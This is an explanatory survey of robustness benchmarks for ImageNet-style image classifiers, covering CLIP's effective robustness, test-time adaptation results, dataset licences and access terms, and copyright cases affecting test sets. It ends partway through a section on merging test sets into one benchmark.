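Nearly all the models in these early tests had learned their final task from ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which can classify ImageNet pictures *zero-shot*, meaning without training on ImageNet's labelled images. The paper tested CLIP on the seven natural shifts from Taori and colleagues' study. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted test sets by up to 75%, far more than any earlier technique.

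Much of this advantage disappeared when the CLIP paper kept the network's features fixed and trained a simple classifier on them with the ImageNet training set. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under the natural shifts fell slightly. Accuracy improved on ImageNetV2, which was built by copying ImageNet's collection process, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. The higher ImageNet score raised the model's predicted accuracy on shifted images while its actual accuracy barely changed, so its effective robustness shrank to roughly that of the best earlier ImageNet models.

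CLIP's training set was larger and more varied than those models' training sets, and CLIP also learned from captions and used a different training objective. Later work mostly points to the variety of the data as the cause of CLIP's robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) rules out size, because removing training images at random lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Captions do not explain it either, since *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models trained on ImageNet photographs with their original captions lack effective robustness, and that a model trained without language matched CLIP's.

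More varied training data doesn't improve robustness equally under every shift. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) compared six sources of training data and found that none gave the most robust models under every shift. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) tested robustness to ten visual factors, such as shape and pattern. CLIP models were more robust than ImageNet models on six, and the result for each factor varied with the training source. The most direct evidence comes from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who removed renditions from the training data. CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch then fell most of the way towards that of an ImageNet-trained model, but it barely changed on photographs.

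### A baseline that favours one side

Effective robustness is harder to interpret when models are trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a large collection of Flickr images. The YFCC models seemed more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test set, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when a YFCC test set was used instead.

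The reversal follows from the formula. A model tends to score lower on "ordinary" images from another model's training distribution. This lowers its predicted accuracy under the shift, so the same shifted score looks more impressive. Zero-shot CLIP benefits from this when ImageNet is the baseline. Comparing such models fairly requires more than one ordinary test set, so that each model is measured at least once on data like its own. The exact size of CLIP's advantage on renditions therefore depends on the choice of baseline, but the advantage is real, since the experiments on its training data changed the accuracy itself.

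### Recent scores side by side

All the scores from 2020 and 2021 are now outdated. *DINOv3* (2025) tested much stronger models by using ImageNet to train a simple classifier on each model's fixed features. The DINOv3 model and its predecessor DINOv2 learn from images alone, while PEcore and SigLIP 2 also learn from text. The paper reports ImageNet-C results as error, so lower is better.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C (error) |
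|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |

DINOv3 has the lowest error on corruptions and comes close to the best model on every natural set, so one model can be strong on both kinds of shift. But corruption scores do not reliably predict scores on natural sets. DINOv2 handles corruptions clearly better than SigLIP 2, yet it is 12 points worse on ObjectNet and 11 points worse on ImageNet-R. Across the nine models that *DINOv3* tested in this way, the correlation between doing well on ImageNet-C and doing well on ObjectNet is 0.72, but it falls to 0.39 without the weakest model, Franca. These figures are rough because there are so few models, but they show how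 much a single model that is worse at everything can raise a correlation.

Li and colleagues point out that web-scale training also makes it less clear what the synthetic score measures. A model that has seen both blurred photographs and cartoons in training can do well on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R without robustness to one carrying over to the other.

Evidence from 2026 comes from test-time adaptation, in which a model updates its parameters using the test images without their labels. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* compared more than 20 adaptation methods, including some that do not update the parameters. It applied them all to the same small CLIP model, which has 66.7% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images before adaptation. The average for natural shifts covers ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and the average for corruptions covers ImageNet-C.

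| Method | What it updates | Natural average | Corruption average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 57.2% | 25.5% |
| TPS | A shift in the text features of each class | 63.0% | 27.4% |
| BATCLIP | Parameters inside the network, such as normalisation layers | 57.5% | 30.9% |
| R-TPT | The text prompt, to resist adversarial examples | 59.6% | 4.5% |

Whoever builds a synthetic set decides how severe it is, so the much lower corruption scores do not show that corruptions are harder in general. The changes within each column are more informative. TPS gained almost 6 points on the natural sets and only 2 on corruptions, while BATCLIP gained more than 5 points on corruptions and almost nothing on the natural sets. R-TPT improved the natural average but left the model almost unable to classify corrupted images. A developer who compares these methods by only one of the averages could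 choose one that does little for accuracy on the other kind of shift, or greatly reduces it.

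## What the licences and access terms say

Testing a model on both natural and synthetic shifts requires several datasets, each with its own conditions. Some conditions are part of a *licence*, a rights holder's permission to use a work. Others are *access terms*, a contract that a user accepts to obtain a dataset, whoever owns its images. When someone passes on a copy, a public licence usually extends to the recipient, while access terms generally bind only the people who agreed to them.

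### Four layers of rights

A foggy photograph of a dog in ImageNet-C can involve four layers of rights, each with a different person or institution behind it.

| Layer | Who controls it | In the case of the foggy dog |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the picture | Usually the photographer or artist | The photographer who put the dog on the web |
| Rights in the labels and the compilation | The people who chose and labelled the pictures | ImageNet's organisers, so far as the law gives them such rights |
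| Licence of the code repository | The programmers | Hendrycks and Dietterich, who wrote the fog program |
| Access contract | Whoever hands out the data | Princeton and Stanford, which provide ImageNet |

Dataset pages often show a single licence label, such as "MIT", without indicating which of these layers it covers. ImageNet's maintainers are clearer than most about copyright in the images. They state that ImageNet does not own it, and they describe their work as compiling an accurate list of web images for each WordNet concept.

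Google's Open Images, a large collection of labelled web photographs, has separate licences for its annotations and images. According to Scrapbox's *Open Image dataset*, Google licenses the annotations under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence, and lists the images under an older version, CC BY 2.0. Permission to use an image has to come from its photographer, and Google does not guarantee the images' licence status. It tells users to verify each image's licence themselves, which is a lot of work.

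### MIT, Apache 2.0 and Creative Commons

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences were written for software. MIT lets anyone use, copy, change, share and sell the software, as long as copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 allows much the same, but anyone who passes on changed files must mark them as changed. It also grants permission to use contributors' patents that cover the work, though this hardly matters for photographs. Neither licence guarantees that the material doesn't infringe someone else's rights.

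Creative Commons licences are meant for pictures, texts and other creative works. The common ones combine up to three of these four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | Effect on a test set |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution (BY) | Credit the creator, link to the licence and note any changes | A set with photographs by thousands of people needs thousands of credits |
| Non-commercial (NC) | No use aimed mainly at commercial advantage or payment | A company may not use the set to develop a product |
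| Share-alike (SA) | Share altered versions only under the same or a compatible licence | Published corrupted copies must keep the share-alike licence |
| No derivatives (ND) | Share only unaltered copies | Nobody may publish a foggy or blurred version |

CC BY, which requires only attribution, and CC BY-SA both allow commercial use. The non-commercial condition depends on how the data is used rather than who uses it, so a company can meet it in a purely scientific study, and a university can break it by using the data in a service it sells.

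### ImageNet's seven terms

ImageNet's terms are an access contract. Researchers who request access to the full database must agree to seven points:

1. They may use the database only for non-commercial research and education.
2. Princeton and Stanford give no warranty of any kind, including a warranty that the database infringes nobody's rights.
3. Researchers take full responsibility for their use. They must defend and compensate the universities and the ImageNet team if that use leads to a legal claim, including one over copies of copyrighted images that they make from the database.
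4. They may give research associates and colleagues access, but only after those people have agreed to the same terms.
5. The universities may end a researcher's access at any time.
6. If a researcher works for a for-profit company, the terms also bind the company, and the researcher declares that he or she has the authority to accept them on its behalf.
7. The law of New Jersey applies to disputes.

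ImageNet's download page also points to Kaggle, a data science website, for the ImageNet-1k subset. Anyone who gets the images there should check Kaggle's conditions.

The sixth term implies that company researchers can apply. The contract restricts use to non-commercial purposes but does not define "non-commercial". An engineer at a camera maker could probably publish a comparison of network designs under these terms, but using ImageNet scores to choose the network for next year's camera is probably commercial use. Many cases are less clear, such as a published study whose results later guide a product.

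The second and third terms move the legal risk from the universities to the researcher. If a photographer sued Princeton because a researcher had printed her picture in a book, the researcher would have to pay for Princeton's defence and any damages. An academic may carry this risk personally, because the sixth term binds only commercial employers.

The fifth of ImageNet's terms sets no notice period for ending access and requires no reason. By contrast, nobody can withdraw a Creative Commons licence from a user who keeps to its conditions. ImageNet's terms also do not specify what happens to existing copies when access ends, or whether a researcher may keep using a model trained on those copies.

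The fourth term matters most for derived test sets. A professor can give the images to a new student who has accepted the terms, but posting them on an open website gives them to people who have not. The terms do not mention altered images, but they seem to cover a noisy copy in which the photograph is still recognisable. The third term expressly covers copies that a researcher makes from the database, which weakens the argument that a noisy copy belongs to a new dataset outside the contract.

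### ObjectNet's licence

ObjectNet's makers commissioned their own photographs, and a copy of the licence, Hugging Face's *objectnet / LICENSE*, describes them as owners of the source images. They allow both research and commercial use under terms derived from CC BY 4.0, with two additional clauses:

- Nobody may use ObjectNet to tune the parameters of any model.
- Anyone who posts individual images to the web must include their one-pixel red border.

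Derivatives of the dataset must also carry attribution.

In practice, ObjectNet's terms are almost the reverse of ImageNet's. They let a company test a commercial product on the dataset, which ImageNet's terms prohibit, but they don't let a student train a classifier on it for a course project, which ImageNet's terms allow.

The licence for the test set made by Barbu and colleagues is "derived from" CC BY 4.0 but adds a clause against using the set to tune models. Ordinary CC BY 4.0 has no rule against training a model. The owner of a work can add one, but the result is a different licence. An online directory of datasets lists the set simply as "Creative Commons Attribution 4.0", so a developer who relied on that entry could break the tuning clause without knowing that it exists.

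The border clause applies to pictures on the web, so a tester may still crop the border off before running a model. Hugging Face's *ObjectNet (720P Shortest Edge)*, a resized copy of the dataset, comes with a warning that the border in the original files is two pixels wide, not one as their description says. Removing only one pixel leaves a thin red frame around every picture. For the resized copy, both pixels were removed, the larger pictures were shrunk until the shorter side measured 720 pixels, and a one-pixel border was added back.

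To download this copy, users must share their contact details and click to accept ObjectNet's terms. The terms here are both a copyright licence and an access contract.

### Does adapting a model during a test count as tuning?

Test-time adaptation, which updates a model on the unlabelled test images, became common only after ObjectNet came out in 2019, and Barbu and colleagues do not discuss it. At least two research teams have since used it on ObjectNet.

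Taesiri and colleagues, who built ImageNet-Hard, ran a method called MEMO. For each test image, MEMO makes 16 altered copies, x₁ to x₁₆. If p(y | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to class y for copy i, the average over the copies is

q(y) = [p(y | x₁) + … + p(y | x₁₆)] / 16

MEMO then changes the model's parameters to reduce the entropy of this average,

H = −(sum over all classes y of q(y) · log q(y))

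The entropy is low when the average puts most of the probability on one class, so reducing it pushes the model towards the same confident answer for every copy. The changed model then classifies the original image. On ObjectNet, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 rose from 35.9% to 38.4%, or to 38.9% when Taesiri and colleagues made the copies by random cropping instead of MEMO's usual mix of alterations.

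Press and colleagues adapted models for a different purpose, to estimate a model's accuracy on a new, unlabelled dataset by counting how many of its answers change during adaptation. ObjectNet was one of their 23 test datasets. Their adaptation method, RDumb, updates the parameters of the network's normalisation layers on batches of 64 images and resets them to their original values after every 1,000 steps. Each cycle processes up to 64,000 images, more than ObjectNet contains.

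Read literally, the clause covers both experiments. The licence forbids tuning "the parameters of any model", and the ObjectNet paper rules out updating them "for any reason". The clause makes no exception for updates that are small, temporary or made without labels.

MEMO has a better defence in the clause's purpose. Barbu and colleagues banned fine-tuning because it encourages overfitting to particular datasets. In its standard form, MEMO returns to the original parameters for each image, so no model fitted to ObjectNet remains after the test. This defence is weaker for RDumb, whose parameter changes build up over many images.

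However, Barbu and colleagues treated even their own fine-tuning experiment, which measured how hard the dataset is, as an exception to the rule. The experiment used labels, which MEMO does not, but the exception suggests that they did not consider a scientific purpose enough to permit fine-tuning. The safer reading is that test-time adaptation on ObjectNet needs the makers' permission whenever it changes a model's parameters.

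Other ways of using the test images are harder to place:

| Procedure | What changes | Does the tuning clause cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging a model's answers over several crops | Nothing in the model | No |
| Recalculating the averages and variances in normalisation layers | Stored statistics, which the training algorithm does not learn as parameters | Unclear |
| Learning a text prompt or a shift in the text features | A few added numbers, while the original network stays the same | Probably |
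| MEMO | The network's parameters, for one image at a time | Yes, by its wording |
| RDumb | Parameters of the normalisation layers, across many images | Yes, by its wording |
| Choosing between finished models by their ObjectNet scores | Nothing in any of the models | Probably not |

A developer who compares hundreds of models on ObjectNet can still overfit to it. Barbu and colleagues expected this, and their answer was to collect a new version of the dataset regularly.

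Creative Commons' standard licences do not restrict uses that the law already allows without permission. If ObjectNet's adapted licence works the same way, the clause might not bind someone whose national law permits the copying involved in adaptation. A user who clicked to accept the terms could still be in breach of contract.

### The terms of the main sets

The table lists the stated terms and picture sources of the main ImageNet variants. The terms in the first five rows come from the makers' own publications or direct copies of them. The rest come from an appendix in which Press and colleagues list the licences of their test datasets.

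| Set | Stated terms | Where the pictures came from |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Access contract, non-commercial research and education only | Photographs from the web |
| ObjectNet | CC BY 4.0 with two additional clauses | Photographs that the makers commissioned and own |
| ImageNet-C | Apache 2.0 | Altered ImageNet photographs |
| ImageNet-R | MIT | Renditions from the web |
| ImageNet-Hard | MIT | Earlier test sets, including ObjectNet |
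| ImageNetV2 | MIT | Photographs from Flickr |
| ImageNet-C-bar | MIT | Altered ImageNet photographs |
| Stylized-ImageNet | MIT | Altered ImageNet photographs |
| ImageNet-3DCC | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Altered ImageNet photographs |
| ImageNet-D, the older set | Apache 2.0 | DomainNet's web images and game drawings |

Press and colleagues also list NINCO, the replacement for ImageNet-O, as MIT-licensed. For the Backgrounds Challenge they give a web address but no licence. Papers that use ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch usually list them as MIT-licensed. DomainNet sometimes appears with a "fair use license", but fair use is an exception in United States copyright law that applies without a licence.

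Only ObjectNet's creators claim to own the pictures in their test set. Several sets made from ImageNet photographs are labelled with licences that are more permissive than ImageNet's terms. For example, a company may not use an ImageNet photograph commercially, but the licence on a copy with added noise appears to allow the company to sell that copy.

### Why the lists disagree

Papers often list the licences of their datasets in an appendix, and these lists contradict one another. For example, Press and colleagues give the licence of ImageNet-C as Apache 2.0, while other papers give it as CC BY 4.0 or unknown.

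The code repository has an Apache 2.0 licence. Hendrycks and Dietterich write in its instructions that it contains "the datasets and some code", so they may well have meant the licence to cover the images too. But the repository does not contain the images. It is only 72.8 megabytes, or about 19 bytes for each of ImageNet-C's 3.75 million images, and the instructions link to Zenodo, an archive for research data. The smaller corrupted sets are also on Zenodo, in separate deposits: *Tiny ImageNet-C and Tiny ImageNet-P* (2019), a file of 7.4 gigabytes, and *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019).

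The CC BY 4.0 entry probably describes the ImageNet-C deposit on Zenodo, since uploaders there can choose a licence for each deposit. Whoever entered "Unknown" probably looked for a licence on the pictures themselves and did not accept the repository's. All three entries could therefore have been written in good faith to describe different layers.

Press and colleagues list the MIT licence for ImageNet-C-bar, a different set from ImageNet-C. The printed names differ only by a line over the C, so a reader could easily mistake MIT for a fourth ImageNet-C licence.

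ImageNet-R's MIT label belongs to the code repository of Hendrycks and colleagues. At 14.5 megabytes, the repository is too small to hold the dataset's 30,000 pictures, which are on a server at Berkeley. The project's instructions give no separate terms for the pictures.

For ObjectNet, the conflicting entries are harder to defend. "CC BY 4.0" is the licence that the makers started from, but the label omits the two clauses they added. Press and colleagues list ObjectNet as MIT, which matches nothing in the makers' terms. Their appendix is headed "Software Licenses", so they may have been recording the terms of code, but the entry links to the dataset's website. The MIT entry is most likely a mistake, and it matters because the MIT licence has no clause on tuning.

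In 2023, someone who had not helped make the data uploaded a copy of a dataset by Hendrycks and Dietterich to Zenodo, partly because an older download link might soon stop working. The uploader reasoned that the Apache 2.0 licence allows distribution. The uploader also noted that nobody had filled in the copyright holder's name in the licence on GitHub, and that Hendrycks and Dietterich were most likely the holders. Uploading a copy is a sensible way to preserve research data if the licence covers the pictures, but if it covers only the code, the uploader had no permission from the photographers.

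### What a label can cover on an altered photograph

A licence can grant only the rights that the licensor has the authority to grant. Creative Commons states this in the text that accompanies its licences, and notes that other people may still hold rights in the material. The same limit applies to the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences.

Hendrycks and Dietterich can license the programs and instructions they wrote for ImageNet-C, and anything original they added to the pictures. They probably added little that is original, since the noise program changes each pixel by a random amount and leaves the photographer's composition intact. Their licence cannot replace the photographer's permission, which ImageNet could not have given them because it does not own the copyright.

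An Apache or MIT label cannot release anyone from ImageNet's contract. A researcher who has accepted its seven terms is still bound by them after downloading ImageNet-C from Zenodo, though whether the terms cover copies that someone else altered is debatable. A person who never accepted them is probably not bound, but still needs the photographer's permission or a legal exception. Hendrycks and Dietterich may have had their own agreement with ImageNet to publish the altered images, but their instructions do not mention one.

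ImageNet-3DCC has a stricter licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, which is closer to ImageNet's terms because both exclude commercial use. But ImageNet-3DCC's creators, like ImageNet-C's, do not own the underlying photographs, so they cannot permit even non-commercial use of them.

Taesiri and colleagues released ImageNet-Hard under the MIT licence, but it includes photographs from ObjectNet and altered copies of ImageNet images. Each picture remains under the terms of its source. ObjectNet's tuning and border clauses therefore still apply to its photographs, and fine-tuning a model on all of ImageNet-Hard would break ObjectNet's licence. The MIT licence can cover what the team made, such as the selection and the checked labels, to the extent that the law protects them.

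A dataset's stated licence is more reliable when its makers release only their own work. ReaL, Beyer and colleagues' relabelling of the ImageNet validation set, is usually listed under Apache 2.0. It consists of new labels, which users combine with their own copy of the photographs, so the licence does not need to cover the photographs.

The ImageNet-C corruption code offers the same advantage. Under its Apache 2.0 licence, a company can use the code commercially to build a corrupted test set from photographs it owns. Scores on that set would not be comparable with published ImageNet-C results, because the photographs would differ. An academic who has accepted ImageNet's terms can run the code on the original validation images and avoid the question of what the Zenodo label covers. This comes closer to the published test, although scores on images corrupted in memory do not exactly match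 scores on the released files.

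## Copyright in the photographs underneath

Running the corruption code on ImageNet's own validation images avoids a doubtful licence label, but still means copying photographs that belong to other people. ImageNet does not own its images, and those in ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch also came from websites. Some Flickr photographers permit reuse of individual pictures under a Creative Commons licence, but an MIT label on the whole set does not show which pictures these are.

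An image in ImageNet-R can have two rights holders. Someone who photographs a friend's painting of a dog has, at most, rights in the photograph, while the friend keeps the rights in the painting. ObjectNet avoids these problems because its makers own its photographs.

### Tracing a licence back to its sources

Rajbahadur, Tuck and colleagues (2022), in *Can I use this publicly available dataset to build commercial AI software?*, propose a way to check whether a dataset's licence is consistent with the terms of the places its pictures came from. The team, from Huawei and two Canadian universities, works through these steps:

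1. An engineer finds the dataset's official source and records its licence.
2. The engineer lists every website and dataset that supplied the pictures, then the sources of those datasets, and so on.
3. For each source, the engineer searches a web archive for the terms in force when the makers probably collected the pictures. The team assumes that this was the year the dataset came out or the year before.
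4. A lawyer lists what each licence permits and requires.
5. A use counts as permitted only if the dataset's licence and the licences of all its sources permit it.

CIFAR-10's website asks users only to cite a technical report, which one team read as permission for every use. But CIFAR-10 is a subset of Tiny Images, whose makers took pictures from seven search engines and photo sites: Google, Flickr, Ask, AltaVista, Picsearch, Webshots and Cydral. Several of these, including Google and Flickr, had stricter terms. After taking those terms into account, the team concluded that a company could use the pictures for benchmarking and research, but could not add labels to them, alter them, pass them on, or sell a model trained on them or that model's output.

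Running a model on CIFAR-10 therefore passes the check, but making and publishing CIFAR-10-C, which alters the pictures and redistributes them, would not. The evidence is incomplete, because the team found no terms for Tiny Images or Cydral and had to use versions of the Ask and Webshots terms from outside the right period.

Rajbahadur and colleagues applied the method to five more image datasets: ImageNet, Cityscapes, MS COCO, FFHQ and VGGFace2. They found that none of the six clearly allows a company to sell a product containing a model trained on it. Cityscapes is the only one whose makers created all the data themselves, which makes its licence more reliable, but that licence still rules out commercial use. MS COCO's annotations are available for commercial use under CC BY 4.0, but its photographs are not.

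The study also lists FFHQ and VGGFace2 as open to commercial distribution under certain conditions. This is hard to accept, since both have non-commercial Creative Commons licences.

The method examines websites' terms and not the licences of individual pictures, so it can also wrongly reject a photograph that its owner has released for commercial use, or accept one that somebody uploaded without any right to it. Rajbahadur and colleagues left out individual licences because no lawyer could read thousands of them. They also left out fair use and similar exceptions, which can make a licence unnecessary.

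### Fair use in the United States

Section 107 of the US Copyright Act sets out fair use and names research and scholarship among its examples. A research purpose is not enough on its own, because courts weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the original work;
- how much of the work the user copied;
- the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

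According to Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026), courts have begun to distinguish less sharply between the first fair use factor (the purpose and character of the use) and the fourth (its effect on the market for the original) since the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision. A use that serves the same purpose as the original is also likely to compete with it.

Private testing does well on both factors. The tester copies whole photographs, but the result is an accuracy score, which nobody would buy in place of a photograph. Posting the same photographs for download is harder to defend, because anyone can then use them as pictures. The tiny images in CIFAR-10 threaten a photographer's sales less than the larger ones in ImageNet.

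Courts have reached different results in recent AI cases. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had copied Thomson Reuters' editorial material to train a competing legal research tool. The opinion by Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, relied heavily on ROSS's aim of competing directly and its use of the material for a very similar purpose. Meta, however, won a case brought by a group of authors. In its *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated Meta's copying as fair use "based on the evidence presented at summary judgment".

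Both cases concern text that companies used for training, so they settle little about photographs in a test set. The reasoning about competition favours academic testers, who do not sell photographs, but it helps less when a dataset maker gives away pictures that a photographer sells.

### Text and data mining in the European Union

The European Union has no general fair use rule. Its 2019 copyright directive instead contains two exceptions for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of digital material to produce information such as patterns or correlations.

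Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. They may keep the copies securely, including to verify results, and contracts cannot override this right. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy lawfully accessible works for mining and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Rights holders can opt out of Article 4, but not Article 3. Rajbahadur and colleagues mention only a non-commercial exception in EU law and so overlook Article 4.

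The leading case on image datasets is *Kneschke v. LAION*. LAION, the non-profit association behind LAION-400M, also built a dataset of 5.85 billion image–text pairs. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains that LAION downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website to compare it with its description. The agency's terms prohibited automated downloading. LAION's dataset contains links, not pictures, so the dispute concerns the copy LAION made while building it, as Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) explains.

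LAION argued that the copy was temporary, that making it was text and data mining, and that Kneschke had implicitly consented. Two Hamburg courts accepted the mining defence, in September 2024 and December 2025, according to Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2 text and data mining under court scrutiny*. The appeal court held that a non-commercial association for AI research can rely on Germany's version of Article 3 (Hogan Lovells, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*). According to heise online's *AI Training*, the court also found the agency's opt-out insufficient because it was in plain language. If that view stands, many photographers who object in plain language have not opted out of Article 4.

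The ruling is not final. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026). Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision.

Even a final victory for LAION would leave questions open because, as Pesch (2025) points out in *The case of LAION*, the first ruling covers only the preparation of training datasets. Testing a classifier also seems to fit the definition of mining, since a program analyses pictures to produce information about error rates. In a later ruling against OpenAI, a Munich court refused to apply the general exception to song lyrics that a model had memorised (Mondaq, *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*). Ordinary testing avoids that problem because it does not change the model, so the model cannot memorise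 the test pictures.

Neither exception allows a dataset maker to post the pictures publicly. German law lets non-commercial researchers share copies with a defined group for joint research, or with individual outsiders who check the results, but they must stop sharing when the research or checking ends. The table compares the three rules. Its entries on testing and fair use are judgements rather than settled law.

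| Rule | Copying pictures to build a set | Testing a model on them | Posting them for download |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fair use | Possible for anyone, decided case by case | Strong case, especially for research | Uncertain |
| EU Article 3 | Allowed for research organisations with lawful access | Probably allowed for scientific research | Not covered |
| EU Article 4 | Allowed for anyone, unless the rights holder has opted out | Probably allowed, under the same condition | Not covered |

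Copyright is also territorial. Copying a test set in the United States needs a separate justification, even if a German institute compiled the set lawfully under Article 3.

### EVOX v. Stanford

A lawsuit in California may clarify how far fair use protects researchers who post datasets. EVOX Productions photographs new cars and licenses the pictures to car dealers and websites. It sued Stanford and three other universities over car photographs that researchers had gathered from the web.

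On 23 July 2025, the court dismissed the claims against Rice University and Baylor College of Medicine because it lacked jurisdiction over them. It also dismissed the claim that Stanford had contributed to infringement by others, but allowed EVOX to revise it. The claim that Stanford itself had infringed went ahead, as BYU's *The Race Isn't Over* explains. The court decided only that EVOX's allegations, if true, could support this claim, not that Stanford had broken the law.

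In its *Second Amended Complaint* (November 2025), EVOX Productions alleges that Stanford posted 11,364 of its photographs on one server, and says it had so far matched 7,875 of them to copyright registrations. EVOX also alleges that Stanford offered 225 more as part of the "Stanford Cars Dataset" as recently as January 2023, and that other websites then copied them. It says that a company that makes software for reading licence plates used Stanford Cars to improve its model.

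EVOX Productions argues that Stanford is responsible for other people's copying, first because Stanford could have prevented it with a password, and second because Stanford posted the pictures so that others would download them. EVOX describes sharing data so that others can check results as "standard academic practice", but argues that this does not excuse Stanford. If a court accepted that argument, it could apply to almost any public test set made of other people's photographs.

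In March 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* made such claims harder to win. Rzonca, Jacobs and Simler (2026) explain in *In Vacating $1 Billion Judgment, the Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement* that a plaintiff must now show that the defendant induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. The password argument looks weak under this rule. The argument about Stanford's purpose fits the rule better, but EVOX would still have to show that the people who downloaded the pictures infringed its copyright, and some of their research may have been fair use.

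Stanford filed its answer in March 2026 and relies on fair use. It had raised the defence earlier, but the judge called it "inapplicable" when ruling on the original complaint, because EVOX was not focusing on the creation of the dataset, the training of a model or the research papers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Was ImageNet offered illegally?* objects that these activities are hard to separate from the posting of the pictures. They are closely related, but a court could accept fair use for Stanford's research and still reject it for the public download page. The parties are due to begin filing arguments for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, in December 2026.

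EVOX's factual allegations concern collections of car pictures, although ChatGPT Is Eating the World calls the case a suit over ImageNet. The word "ImageNet" appears in those allegations only as part of two web addresses on a Stanford server. A ruling would therefore not decide whether ImageNet infringes copyright, but its reasoning could still affect ImageNet, which also contains web photographs that researchers collected without licences. EVOX has a stronger argument about lost sales than most Flickr users would, because it earns its income by licensing these pictures.

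### Hosting someone else's dataset

EVOX filed another lawsuit in July 2026 against several AI companies, including Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. Most of the suit concerns image generators, but one claim is about hosting Stanford Cars. EVOX Productions' *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) alleges that Hugging Face offers a copy with 8,144 pictures, 225 of them EVOX's, and that users have downloaded it at least 90,000 times. By that count, EVOX's photographs make up less than 3% of the copy, so a dataset can lead to a lawsuit even if nearly all its photographers have no objection.

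US law can protect a host from damages for material its users upload. Among other conditions, the host must register an agent to receive copyright complaints and must remove infringing material when notified. EVOX Productions alleges that Hugging Face registered its agent only in April 2025, after distributing the dataset more than 5,000 times. If that is true, Hugging Face may lack this protection for downloads before that date, but EVOX would still have to prove infringement.

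On 12 October 2026, three other defendants asked the court to dismiss the claims against them and gave notice of a hearing on 11 January 2027. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) lists no such request from Hugging Face. The court has not yet ruled on the hosting claim.

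## Merging several test sets into one benchmark

No single test set covers every kind of distribution shift, so researchers often test a model on several and combine the results. A benchmark might, for example, merge ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-C and ObjectNet. Merging these six is difficult because they use different class lists, the largest has 500 times as many images as the smallest, and their terms impose different restrictions.

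### Matching the classes

ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-C use all 1,000 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each use 200 of them, though not the same 200. Every label in these five sets is an ImageNet class, so the builder doesn't need to convert labels from one set of classes to another.

ObjectNet has 313 classes of household objects, but only 113 of them match ImageNet classes. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 29 shifted test sets, includes only the 18,574 ObjectNet pictures in those shared classes.

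A match can also be one-to-many. The resized copy of ObjectNet on Hugging Face lists one or more overlapping ImageNet classes for each picture. If "bicycle" overlaps with ImageNet's "mountain bike" and "tandem bicycle", the tester should accept either answer. If M(o) is the set of ImageNet classes that match ObjectNet class o, an answer is correct if it belongs to M(o).

The builder could instead keep only the classes that all six sets share, so that class differences no longer affect comparisons between sets. But ObjectNet contains only household objects, so the benchmark would lose every animal class and keep at most 113 classes.

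### Which answers the model may give

An ImageNet classifier assigns a probability to each of its 1,000 classes. The tester can take the most probable of all 1,000 as the model's answer, or only the most probable class on the test set's own list, K:

answer = the class k in K with the highest probability p(k | x)

Suppose a model, shown a cartoon of a lighthouse, assigns 40% probability to "comic book", 35% to "lighthouse" and less to every other class. It wrongly answers "comic book" when all 1,000 classes are allowed, but correctly answers "lighthouse" when the choice is limited to a shorter list K that includes "lighthouse" but not "comic book". For a fixed model, shortening the list can never lower accuracy, because if the correct class has the highest probability among all 1,000, it also has the highest among any subset that includes it.

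The shorter list also raises the score that guessing would earn. The effect is small for a single guess but large for tests that count an image as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Taesiri and colleagues calculated such chance levels for their zooming experiments:

| Classes on the list | One guess | 36 different guesses |
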